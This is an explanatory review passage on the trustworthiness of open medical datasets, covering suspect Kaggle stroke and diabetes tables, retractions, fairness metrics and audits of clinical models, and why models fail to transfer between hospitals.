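The 18 HbA1c values are the hardest to explain. Laboratories normally report HbA1c to one decimal place, so results between 4% and 14% could take 101 different values, and a group of 100,000 real people should produce most of them. Two of the innocent explanations, deleted records and grouped values, involve undocumented changes that would make the tables unfit for clinical use even if the patients were real. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the tables' authenticity and that researchers should not use them to inform research or practice, but they don't claim to have proved that someone invented the data.

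### Where the models went

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies with prediction models built on the two tables. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that the studies came from 32 countries and that 67% of the stroke studies and 80% of the diabetes studies made practical recommendations. Researchers had turned 11 of the models into computer or phone tools, and two stroke risk calculators were still online in 2026.

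Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes three further models with evidence of use in clinical practice: one intended for a hospital in Indonesia, one that had supposedly diagnosed a stroke, and one that its makers were introducing at a local heart clinic. These claims come from the researchers' own papers, which may exaggerate how much the models were used, and none of the reports describes harm to a patient. A medical device patent held by Caltech and the University of Southern California also cites one of the 125 models.

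Eighty-six review articles cite the models, spreading them more widely. Barnett calls this "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review check the original data. This spread through reviews started well before 2026. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, included ten articles that used Kaggle data and only three that used hospitals' electronic records. Gibson's team found no policy documents that cited the models.

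Several papers named a source for the stroke table, but their accounts differed. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, and others credited the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett thinks most of these researchers were "clearly lying", though some may have copied the claim from an earlier paper or a website. A paper can name a false source and still appear to satisfy the provenance items, so journals need to ask for evidence as well as a completed checklist.

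Finding out whether researchers use such tables because they can't get anything better would require comparing the number of papers from each of the 32 countries with how much that country publishes. Some of the evidence points to poor access. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Regression and Classification Models*, a paper on stroke prediction, argues that hospitals hesitate to share even anonymised records, so the few public datasets come from unknown sources that nobody can check. Kaggle also provides computing power, so users don't need their own, as Clifford notes. However, it excludes people who live in countries under American or United Nations sanctions.

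However, the patent belongs to two well-resourced American universities, and Gibson told The Medical Republic that ready-made data speed up research dramatically, which appeals to researchers in any country. The retracted papers described below had authors in Pakistan, the United Kingdom, India and Egypt, none of which is a low-income country. So far, the evidence for pressure to publish quickly is at least as good as the evidence for lack of access.

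### The stroke photographs with celebrities in them

In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper on a model that was supposed to detect strokes from photographs of faces and had been trained on two image collections from Kaggle. Gibson found the paper by searching Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke", and Barnett then scrolled through one of the collections. It contained pictures of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, some of whom appeared several times, although the uploader had described 1,024 images of "different patients".

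Barnett and Gibson used reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online, and found that many of the remaining photographs showed people with Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness on one side of the face caused by a problem with the facial nerve. It can look like a stroke, which needs emergency treatment, so doctors have to tell the two apart. A model trained on photographs of Bell's palsy labelled as stroke learns to identify Bell's palsy as stroke.

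Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle left it online. He then matched four of the photographs to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*, which requires written permission for reuse. Several of them appeared to show a child. Barnett alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle, and by July 2026 Kaggle had removed the collection, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. The page now shows an error message with no explanation, so someone who downloaded the images earlier cannot learn from Kaggle why they were removed.

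Kaggle enforces its rules, which cover copyright but apparently not whether a dataset is scientifically sound. It relies on uploaders to describe their own data. A spokesperson said that the stroke and diabetes tables broke no rules and that such datasets were intended for benchmarking, "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". This describes the tables' uses fairly, but it doesn't help users who never see it. Kaggle also rewards uploaders of popular datasets with rankings and badges, which they can list on a CV.

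*Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on June 29 and took down its text to protect the people pictured. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the same images.

A dataset may stay in use after Kaggle removes it. In 2019 a retired engineer collected more than 2,900 photographs of children from the internet and labelled them as autistic or not autistic, with no confirmed diagnoses and no sign that the families had agreed. Kaggle later removed the collection for breaking its rules. The Transmitter found that the engineer then put the files on Google Drive and that two other users posted what appeared to be copies on Kaggle. Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* reports that the publisher Springer Nature decided to retract 38 publications that relied on the photographs, while the engineering institute IEEE attached warnings to 25 more.

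### "Widely used" is not evidence

In April 2026, *Scientific Reports* retracted a study by researchers in Pakistan and the United Kingdom that used the Kaggle stroke table. According to Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues' *Retraction Note* (2026), the researchers could not provide any further information about the table's provenance or accuracy. In May, the journal retracted an Indian study for similar reasons (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, *Retraction Note*, 2026). The two studies' seven authors all disagreed with the retractions. By July 10, journals had retracted seven of the 125 papers based on the stroke and diabetes tables, or about 6%.

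Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of the first study, had defended it by listing 25 other articles that used the same dataset, arguing that the dataset's continued presence in the literature showed that researchers commonly accepted it. But 26 papers based on one dataset contain no more evidence about patients than one paper does, and if the dataset is fabricated, all 26 are wrong. Independent confirmation would require data from new patients.

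The argument can also become circular. In July 2026 a preprint justified its use of the stroke table by citing the more than 100 articles that had already used it. That number came from Barnett's team, who had counted the articles to warn people about the table.

Heavy reuse of one dataset can make a field look better supported than it is, even when nobody doubts the data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 AI studies and found that 60 of them used the same table of 400 cases, or a direct copy of it. All 60 tried to recognise kidney disease that was already present, and none predicted who would develop it. A reader who counts papers might mistake these for 60 separate successes, although they all used data from the same small group of people.

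Using such data is easier to defend when researchers only want to compare algorithms, but even then the results are weak evidence about which method a hospital should choose. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its 1,000 public records may not come from real patients, and uses them only as a benchmark for its method. This is honest, and the comparison may be useful to programmers. But an algorithm that does best on unnaturally complete data could easily do worse than others on hospital records with many gaps.

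### How copies hide a missing source

People also repackage Kaggle tables and upload them elsewhere. *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness* explains that anyone can upload a dataset to Figshare, Zenodo or the UCI repository, and that these sites can give it a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers use in citations. A DOI only identifies a file, though it also makes the file look more official.

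*Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026), on the Mendeley Data repository, has the same 12 columns as the Kaggle stroke table and the same description, including the misspelt job category "Govt_jov". It has 22,419 records, more than four times as many as the Kaggle table. The description includes no hospital name or dates, and the institution listed is a textile engineering institute. A team that trains a model on the Kaggle table and tests it on this one might believe it has used new patients, but the two files may share an origin.

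Elzeki (2026) states in *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* that the dataset merges three Kaggle tables, on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions, into 143,960 "patient records". Elzeki's team removed duplicates and filled in all missing values. These steps are routine, but they also erase some of the signs that helped Gibson's team recognise the original tables as suspicious.

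### Two small tables from Bangladesh

The same questions apply to Bangladesh's Maternal Health Risk and dengue datasets, because FairHealth, the library built on open data, includes tools based on them. The table below compares Yesmin's documentation of these datasets with how *Machine learning–based prediction of in-hospital deep vein thrombosis* describes an open stroke dataset from China.

| | Chinese stroke dataset | Maternal Health Risk | Bangladesh Dengue |
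|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Four named hospitals in Chongqing | "UCI / Kaggle" | "Kaggle + DGHS" |
| Dates | June 2017 to July 2023 | Not given | Not given |
| Who is included | Adults aged 18 to 90 with a confirmed stroke, minus listed exclusions | Not given | Not given |
| Number of duplicates | Not given | Not given | Not given |

UCI and Kaggle host the maternal table, but neither measured the women. Yesmin also doesn't explain who assigned the 1,014 records to low, medium or high risk. This matters because a risk level is somebody's judgment, not an event such as a haemorrhage. One of FairHealth's rules classifies a woman as high risk if she has high blood pressure and high blood sugar. If whoever labelled the data followed similar rules, a model would only have to learn those rules. The 88.67% accuracy of Yesmin's model may therefore reflect how well it reproduces the labels rather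 than how well it predicts complications.

Yesmin also reports that the model worked about equally well in all eight administrative divisions of Bangladesh. But age is the only demographic field in the public table, so the information about divisions must have come from somewhere else. Yesmin's paper on the library doesn't explain how each record got its division.

The dengue table has a more promising source, because Bangladesh's Directorate General of Health Services (DGHS) reports dengue cases. However, readers can't tell from "Kaggle + DGHS" which of the 4,700 records came from the government. Bangladesh had 321,179 reported cases in 2023 alone, so even if every record came from that year, the table would cover only about 1.5% of them. How those people were chosen could determine what a model learns.

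For example, the dengue model has an AUC of 0.851, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one about 85% of the time. It uses no symptom data and relies mostly on age. Age may affect the risk that strongly in Bangladesh, or the children in the file may have come from a hospital that admits severe cases and the adults from a testing site. Readers can't tell from the published description which explanation is right.

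The two tables may well contain records of real patients, and none of this suggests that anyone fabricated them. Whoever collected the data could answer most of these questions in a page of text.

### Checks to make before using a public file

Most of these checks need only a spreadsheet and a web browser.

1. Find the first version of the file and read the whole description. It should name a hospital, survey or government office, give dates, and explain who was included. Words like "confidential source" or "educational purposes" are a reason to stop.
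2. Look for an article by the people who collected the data, and write to them or to the hospital if anything is unclear. A later paper that merely used the file doesn't count, however often others have cited it.
3. Find out who set the labels, and whether they record an event or an opinion.
4. Count the repeated rows, the missing values and the different values in each column. Gaps may be disguised, as in the stroke table, where "Unknown" in the smoking column means that the information is unavailable.
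5. Check a relationship that any doctor would expect, such as higher HbA1c in people with higher glucose.
6. Run a reverse image search on a few dozen pictures.
7. Search for the dataset's name on Retraction Watch and on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers.

A file that fails the fourth or fifth check needs an explanation from its makers. Passing both is only weak evidence that the data are real, because a competent programmer can generate data with realistic gaps and correlations. The first two checks therefore matter most. A lecturer can still use a file of unknown origin to teach programming, as long as the students know that the patients may not be real.

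## What open datasets can and cannot show about fairness

A medical model can be accurate overall and still miss a disease more often in women than in men. PTB-XL, an open German collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs), lists each patient's sex, so anyone with a laptop can test an ECG model for this fault. Researchers call this a fairness audit. Its result depends on how the auditor measures fairness, which groups the data identify, and how many people in each group have the disease.

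### Three measures, two of which can mislead

For two groups of patients, A and B, auditors often calculate these figures:

disparate impact ratio = (share of A flagged as sick) / (share of B flagged as sick)

demographic parity difference = (share of A flagged as sick) − (share of B flagged as sick)

sensitivity gap = (share of A's sick people flagged) − (share of B's sick people flagged)

Equalized odds, a stricter standard, requires every group to have the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among healthy people.

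Auditors commonly treat a disparate impact ratio below 0.8 as unfair. The threshold comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines, which treat a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another's as a warning sign. That makes sense for jobs if both groups are equally able to do the work. It suits health data less well, because many diseases are more common in one group than in another.

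Suppose 30% of men and 15% of women have a disease, and a perfect test flags everyone who has it and nobody else. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it flags 300 men and 150 women. The parity difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5, which is below the usual threshold of 0.8, even though every result is correct and the sensitivity gap is zero. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the test would have to flag 90 healthy women or miss 113 of the sick men.

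A bad test can also pass. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 men and 200 of the 1,000 women are sick. A test flags 180 sick and 20 healthy men, and 100 sick and 100 healthy women. It flags 200 people of each sex, so the ratio is a perfect 1, but it finds 90% of the sick men and only half of the sick women. FairHealth, the software library built on open data, has a function that computes the parity difference from only the model's predictions and the patients' groups, so the result can't depend on whether the predictions match the diagnoses.

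Differences this large occur in real data. In the Boston heart recordings that *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026) used as a test set, 11.2% of the women and 19.4% of the men had a weakly pumping heart, so a perfect test would have a ratio of 0.58. The gap is wider in PadChest, a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports signs of COPD, a lung disease often caused by smoking, in 6.8% of women's images and 21.8% of men's, so a perfect test would have a ratio of 0.31.

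Some measures of accuracy have the same problem. In the Boston study, each of the two models had an AUC that differed by less than two points between women and men, but an F1 score that was 14 to 15 points lower for women. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both sexes would have an F1 of 47 for women and 61 for men on these data, because a smaller share of the women were sick. The difference in F1 is therefore not evidence that the models perform worse for women.

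The sensitivity gap has a different weakness because it depends on the recorded diagnoses being right. *ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning* (2024) counted heart attacks in All of Us, a large American research programme. Women made up 42% of the patients with a diagnosis code for a heart attack but about 56% of those with a positive blood test for one. Only 21% of the women with a positive test also had the code, compared with 36% of the men. A model that reproduced the codes perfectly would have no sensitivity gap when checked against the codes, but a gap of 15 percentage points when checked against the blood tests. The blood tests are also an imperfect standard, since kidney disease and other conditions can cause a positive result.

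The best argument for still calculating the disparate impact ratio is that it doesn't rely on diagnoses. A low value can therefore prompt an auditor to ask whether a disease is really rarer in one group or whether doctors overlook it there. The ratio can't show which is true, and a developer who simply trains a model to raise it is assuming that doctors overlook the disease.

### FairHealth's ECG result

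Yesmin, who wrote FairHealth, tested a neural network for detecting heart attacks on 4,367 PTB-XL recordings, a fifth of the collection. The disparate impact ratio between the sexes was 0.23. A correction called adversarial debiasing raised it to 0.71, still below the 0.80 that Yesmin treats as the threshold for fairness. The corrected model had an AUC of 0.847.

Adversarial debiasing adds a second network, trained to predict each patient's sex from the first network's internal summary of the heartbeat. Training rewards the first network for recognising heart attacks and penalises it when the second network predicts correctly, so the first network learns to discard information that reveals a patient's sex.

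Different disease rates alone probably don't explain the original ratio of 0.23. Wagner and colleagues report that about 25% of PTB-XL's recordings show a heart attack, recent or old. A perfect detector would have a ratio of 0.23 only if about 40% of one sex's recordings and 9% of the other's showed one. The real difference is unlikely to be that large, so the uncorrected model probably made different mistakes in women and men.

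Whether the correction helped patients is much less clear. A model can raise the ratio by finding more heart attacks in the sex it used to flag less often, but also by giving healthy people of that sex more false alarms or by missing more heart attacks in the other sex. Yesmin's paper doesn't report the sensitivity for each sex or state which sex the model flagged less often. The overall AUC doesn't show which of these changes happened, because it combines both sexes and measures how well the model ranks patients, not whom it flags.

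This would be easy to check. PTB-XL's 6.3-megabyte table of patient details lists the sex and diagnoses for every recording, so anyone can count the women and men who had a heart attack. FairHealth also includes a function for equalized odds. Yesmin plans to add the corrected model to the library, and others could then calculate its sensitivity for each sex. With a hospital's private data, they would have to rely on the figures the developer reported.

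Naeem (2026), in *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*, objects to adversarial debiasing in principle. Healthy women's ECGs differ from men's, for example in having lower voltages and a longer QTc interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to recharge between beats. A model that can't tell the sexes apart can't allow for this. Naeem's model instead receives each patient's age and sex, and its training penalises differences between groups. One of the measures it tries to minimise is the largest value, over all pairs of groups, of

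|sensitivity of A − sensitivity of B| + |false alarm rate of A − false alarm rate of B|

Naeem reports a value of 0.042 on PTB-XL for a measure that suits diagnosis much better than the disparate impact ratio. However, the article gives 47.5% as the share of women in one place and as the share of men in another. According to PhysioNet, the dataset is 48% women and 52% men. If the analysis also swapped the sexes, the size of the gap would be right, but anyone who tried to close it would help the wrong group.

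### Datasets that don't record who the patients were

An auditor can't compare groups that a dataset doesn't identify. Jiang, Ashar and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic reporting in biosignal datasets*, examined the 181 open datasets on PhysioNet in July 2023, 175 of which contained data on people. When a dataset's PhysioNet page lacked demographic information, they also checked its original publications.

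| Information about the patients | Datasets reporting it | Share of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 142 | 81% |
| Age | 139 | 79% |
| Race | 23 | 13% |
| Ethnicity | 14 | 8% |
| All four | 12 | 7% |
| None of the four | 25 | 14% |

About half of the datasets came from the United States and none came from Africa. Excluding pregnancy studies, 51.6% of participants were male, 41.3% were female, and the rest were of unknown sex. On average, datasets of heart recordings had 24% more male than female participants, while critical care datasets had 7% more.

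These figures count datasets, so a study of ten students has as much weight as PTB-XL. But several smaller datasets consist of records from a larger one, and if the larger one doesn't record race, none of the smaller ones can. Jiang and colleagues rightly argue that missing information may be worse than a known imbalance, because an auditor who knows that only a fifth of the patients are women can still report results for women separately, with a wider margin of error.

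Commercial products are no better documented. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. For 95.5% of the devices, the analysis found no demographic information about the patients they were evaluated on.

Adding the missing columns would make patients easier to identify, especially those in minorities. In the same district of 200,000 people, a file with each patient's sex, birth year and one of 20 neighbourhoods would leave practically nobody unique. If the file also gave ethnicity, the members of a minority of 2,000 people would be spread over 3,200 combinations of the other details, and about 54% of them would be unique. Sharing such a file for a fairness audit could therefore expose the people the audit is supposed to protect. A hospital can avoid this by running the audit itself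 and publishing only the totals for each group, though it should withhold very small numbers.

### Why American race categories don't transfer

Jiang and colleagues suggest that databases could base their reporting rules on the US government's standard for data on race and ethnicity. In the datasets they studied, the only ethnicity categories were "Hispanic or Latino", "not Hispanic or Latino" and "unknown". Some researchers had also entered race as ethnicity, or ethnicity as race.

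The American standard for classifying race would be of little use in Malawi, where almost every patient would be classed as "Black or African American", or in Nepal, where almost everyone would be "Asian". An audit needs at least two groups that differ in something that could affect the model. In the United States, race is associated with income, insurance and the hospital a patient can reach, so comparing a model's results by race can reveal many kinds of unequal treatment, but in other countries it is more useful to compare other groups.

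| Division | Why a model might work worse for some patients | What a clinic could record |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | Staff may examine some patients less thoroughly, so their records have gaps | The patient's own description, if it is safe to ask |
| Ethnicity | Inherited blood conditions, such as sickle cell trait, are more common in some groups | The patient's own description, if it is safe to ask |
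| Language | A relative who interprets may leave out symptoms | Language of the consultation |
| Region | Altitude, malaria and diet change what is normal in a blood test | District of residence |
| Distance from a clinic | People who travel far may arrive later and sicker | Travel time |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that race and ethnicity have no universal definition, but propose requiring contributors to report both for every participant. In Rwanda, a low-income country, killers in the 1994 genocide used identity cards that listed ethnicity to find their victims, and the government no longer records it. A Rwandan hospital would probably be unable to meet this requirement. It could record travel time and district, which are less dangerous to ask about and probably more useful for improving care.

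### How many sick people an audit needs

Even a dataset with the right columns may include too few sick people for an audit to show anything. The gap in sensitivity between groups is calculated only from patients who have the disease, so a dataset with thousands of recordings can still be too small.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for better evaluation of ECG models, counts the cases of each heart rhythm in a PTB-XL test set. The set has 152 recordings with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, but only three with supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's main chambers. If a model detects two of the three, its sensitivity is 67%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 99%, which is too wide to tell whether the model detects this rhythm reliably. Dividing the three cases by sex would leave one group with a single case or none.

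With more cases, the margin of error shrinks slowly. Suppose a model detects 40 of 50 sick men and 35 of 50 sick women, which gives sensitivities of 80% and 70%. The 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.17

The gap is therefore 10 points, give or take 17. The model could be 27 points worse for women or 7 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, an auditor needs this many sick people in each group:

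(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

If 15% of women have the disease, an auditor needs to recruit about 1,930 women to find 290 cases. For an outcome that affects 3% of patients, such as death on an ordinary ward, the auditor needs about 9,700 people in each group. A researcher who spent most of a year getting 2,000 paper records typed up, with 60 deaths among them, would have about 30 deaths for each sex and a margin of error of 22 points. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 80% versus 75%, requires far more data, about 1,090 cases per group.

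PTB-XL is just about large enough to compare a model's sensitivity between women and men for its most common disease, heart attack. *ProtoSSL* (2026) reports that the recommended test set has 1,066 recordings from women and 1,132 from men. About 547 of these should show a heart attack, or some 270 per sex if they divide evenly. Only about 130 per sex should show hypertrophy, a thickening or enlargement of the heart. An auditor can get more cases by training the model ten times and testing it each time on a different tenth of the data, but this takes ten times as much computing. Yesmin's ECG audit used only a fifth of the collection. If a fifth of that was for testing, the audit had roughly 110 heart attacks per sex and couldn't have measured a sensitivity gap to better than about 11 points.

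Combining characteristics quickly reduces the number of cases in each group. FairHealth can compare groups defined by both sex and age, which is useful because a model may fail older women in particular. But two sexes and four age bands make eight groups, with about 68 heart attacks in each on the full PTB-XL test set. These groups also form 28 pairs. If an auditor tests every pair at the usual 5% level, one or two will appear to differ by chance even if the model treats everyone equally.

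*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) shows, in an audit of chest X-ray models, that estimates are less precise in small groups. It measured how far the predicted risks were from the true rates, first in all 9,241 images and then in small sets of similar patients. For one model, the uncertainty interval around this difference was 5.7 times as wide in a set of 295 images as in the whole collection. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the expected ratio is √(9,241/295), or about 5.6.

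### The claim about eight Bangladeshi divisions

Yesmin calls the performance of FairHealth's pregnancy model across the eight divisions equitable, and reports that the model was more accurate in divisions with poorer access to healthcare (correlation −0.876). Yesmin suggests that the model therefore works best where specialists are scarcest, which would be very good news but may not be true.

The public table can't show how a model performs in different regions because it has no region column. Ahmed (2020), in *Maternal Health Risk*, lists only age, two blood pressure readings, blood sugar, body temperature, heart rate and risk level. Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, "augmented" the table with "synthetic regional healthcare access scores" for the eight divisions, based on government data. The preprint that Yesmin cites for the regional result, *Explainable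 AI for Maternal Health Risk Prediction in Bangladesh*, also describes these features as synthetic, but the paper on FairHealth leaves this out. The audit therefore compared groups that the researchers had created, so a health official in Sylhet or Barisal can't use it to learn how the model works there.

*Bridging the Trust Gap* doesn't explain how each woman received her score. If the researchers assigned scores at random, the model's accuracy should differ between divisions only by chance. The reported accuracy of 88.67% is 180 correct out of 203 records, a fifth of the table, which leaves about 25 test records per division. With so few records, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points between divisions, which is consistent with the 7.7 Yesmin reports. "Equitable" is also a strange description of this result, since a standard deviation of 7.7 points would typically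 put the best and worst of eight divisions about 20 points apart.

But the scores may not have been random. Yesmin and colleagues found that healthcare access was the model's most important predictor, ahead of every measurement of the woman herself. Random numbers shouldn't predict risk so well. If the researchers gave lower access scores to high-risk women, for example, the score would partly reveal the risk level the model was meant to predict. The "underserved" divisions would then contain more high-risk women, and if those women were easier to classify, the model would be more accurate there even if geography had no real effect.

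A correlation over eight points would be weak evidence even if the divisions were real. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.876 runs from about −0.98 to −0.45, so the relationship could be almost perfect or fairly weak. This interval treats the eight accuracy figures as exact, although each may come from only 25 women. One unusual division can also greatly change the result.

*Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* (2026) found 562 repeated readings among the table's 1,014 records, which would leave only 452 different ones. That study used only the six real measurements and got 179 of 203 predictions right (88.2%). The synthetic scores and other additions in FairHealth's model therefore produced at most one more correct prediction. FairHealth's first release page gave its maternal model's accuracy as 79.3%, which Yesmin doesn't reconcile with the later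 figure.

A real audit would need each woman's division from the clinic that examined her. It would also need about 290 high-risk women in each division to detect a 10-point gap in sensitivity between any two. That is 2,320 high-risk women in all, more than twice the number of records in the table.

### What audits of public data have found

In Fairboard, one of the most thorough recent audits, Ruffle and colleagues tested 18 free models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans, using data from 648 patients in two public American datasets. Some patients' tumours were much harder than others for all the models to outline. Depending on the measure, differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, while differences between models accounted for 4% to 22%. A hospital could therefore fix only part of the problem by choosing a better model.

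The models' performance depended far more on the type of tumour and the extent of surgery than on the patient's sex. They did slightly better on men's tumours than on women's, by 0.13 standard deviations on one measure. The probability that this difference was real was 97%, just under the 97.5% that Ruffle and colleagues required. Newer models tended to be more accurate and to perform more evenly across patients, which suggests that fairness doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but none was guaranteed to perform equally well for all patients.

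The 11,664 results from 18 models came from only 648 patients, all treated at two wealthy American universities. The main analysis included age and sex but not race, income or language. Ruffle and colleagues also released Fairboard as a free dashboard that needs no programming. A hospital in a low-income country could use it to audit a model on its own patients, which may be more useful there than the findings about American patients.

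Audits on different datasets often disagree about which group a model disadvantages. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) tested models that estimate heart rate from a light sensor like the one in a smartwatch. Errors were generally lower for women on two test datasets and consistently higher for women on a third. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found similar variation in chest X-ray models. If biology were the main cause, models should perform worse for the same sex on every dataset. Cropping the breasts out of the images didn't close the gaps between the sexes, and the paper concludes that these gaps depend strongly on the dataset, perhaps because of labelling errors or differences in image quality.

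Training on equal numbers of women and men doesn't ensure that a model performs equally well for both. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) found very mild differences between the sexes when it tested predictions of heart failure on the Harvard–Emory ECG Database, an American collection, and suggests that the database's balance of women and men explains this. But the heart rate study tested the idea directly by training four models on data that were 20%, 50% or 80% female. The equal mix gave the smallest gap in only 7 of 24 comparisons, about as often as a mix picked at random would. Balanced data are still useful because they include enough women for an auditor to measure how well a model performs for them.

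*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) avoids the problem of different disease rates by giving language models pairs of emergency cases that differ only in the patient's gender and asking how urgently each patient needs care. Since the two patients in a pair are equally sick, any difference in the answers comes from the model. For chest pain, DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the urgency of only the woman's case in 91 pairs, and only the man's in about 10. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was nearly five to one.

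This design is promising for low-income countries because it doesn't need a large dataset or recorded patient demographics. A doctor in Kampala could write a hundred cases and change only the patient's language, district or travel time. But the design works only for models that read text, and it can't show whether a model recognises heart attacks in real women, whose symptoms may differ from men's.

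Open data therefore support several kinds of fairness research. Students can develop a new correction on PTB-XL and compare it with older ones on the same patients. They can also repeat a published audit and find its mistakes, as anyone can with FairHealth's ECG result. Researchers can find gaps within the population a dataset covers. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) looked for published heart disease models whose data were open, then used two public datasets to examine them for sex bias.

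If a model performs worse for one group than another in an open dataset, that is enough to disprove a claim that it works equally well for everyone. But finding no gap among German patients is very weak evidence that there is none among Malawian patients, who differ in their diseases, their treatment and the machines used to record their hearts. Models also often lose accuracy when used at another hospital, and the loss may differ between groups.

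### People who never reach a clinic

Patient records leave out people who never became patients. *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), an article about southern Africa from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, warns that an apparently objective measure of need may instead reflect who can reach a clinic and which clinics have working digital systems. Poor and rural people are the most likely to be missing, and an audit of the records can overlook them. The article presents a framework rather than measurements.

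Suppose a district has 600 people with tuberculosis in its main town and 400 in remote villages. About 90% of those in the town reach the clinic, compared with 25% of those in the villages. A model that reads chest X-rays detects 80% of the cases in each group.

| | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 600 | 400 |
| Reach the clinic | 540 | 100 |
| Detected by the model | 432 | 80 |
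| Sensitivity in the audit | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all cases detected | 72% | 20% |

The audit finds no gap, although a sick person in town is more than three times as likely to be diagnosed as a sick villager. A perfect model would raise the share of sick villagers who are diagnosed only from 20% to 25%. If the clinic instead paid for transport and half of the sick villagers came, the existing model would detect 40% of all village cases.

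The true gap may be wider. Villagers who make a long journey are often very ill, and advanced tuberculosis is usually easier to see on an X-ray. The model's 80% sensitivity among them could therefore overstate how well it detects milder disease in villagers who stayed at home. More records from the same clinic can't correct this.

Researchers can get better data by going to people, including those who haven't sought care. Gavi reports that one programme in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, had used AI-assisted chest X-rays to screen more than 450,000 people from 33 mobile clinics by the end of 2024. Such screening still misses people who are too sick to walk to the van or can't leave work. Where no such programme exists, household surveys can show how many people are missing from health records. The Demographic and Health Surveys, for example, interview women at home and ask where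 they gave birth, so a researcher can estimate what share of births in each region would never appear in a hospital's records.

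## Whether models built on open data work in other hospitals

A model trained on X-rays from Maryland may do very well on other X-rays from Maryland but badly on X-rays from Malawi. Only external validation, which means testing the model on patients from another place or period, can reveal this. In *From theoretical models to practical deployment*, Krones and Walker (2024) cite a 2021 analysis in which 72% of recent clinical machine learning studies had not tested their models at more than one site.

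### What differs from one hospital to another

"Distribution shift" means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Five kinds cause most of the problems in medicine, and they need different remedies.

| Difference | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Advanced HIV makes tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray | Retrain on local patients |
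| Disease frequency | Few of the people tested are sick, so most alarms are false | Change the threshold |
| Equipment | A cheaper ultrasound machine produces less detailed images | Retrain on local images |
| Treatment habits | The software suggests a drug that the hospital can't get | Rewrite the advice with local doctors |
| Labels | One hospital counts only cases with a positive laboratory test, another accepts a doctor's judgment | Agree on a definition before testing |

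A hospital can sometimes tell without a test that a model won't work there, because the model needs a measurement the hospital can't take. One South African model predicts which patients with suspected COVID-19 will do badly, but it needs a reading from a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* (2023) warns that this may limit the model's use in lower-income countries.

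Differences in how hospitals treat patients are harder to foresee. IBM's Watson for Oncology, an early program that recommended cancer treatments, agreed with doctors in 12% to 96% of cases, depending on the cancer. *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* (Ciecierski-Holmes, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of the treatments it suggested were too expensive for the patient or not available.

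### How disease frequency changes the meaning of a result

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | 20% are sick | 2% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 200 | 20 |
| Sick people flagged | 170 | 17 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 170 / 250 = 68% | 17 / 115 = 15% |

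The general formula is

share right = (sensitivity × frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

The test is equally good at both clinics. At the second, though, nearly six healthy people go for further examination for every sick person the test finds. For 68% of its positive results there to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 99.2%. A model tuned on a hospital's sickest patients can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a village screening programme.

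Where a disease is very common, a negative result is less reliable. If 70% of patients are sick, the same test gives negative results to 270 healthy people and 105 sick ones, so 28% of those results are wrong.

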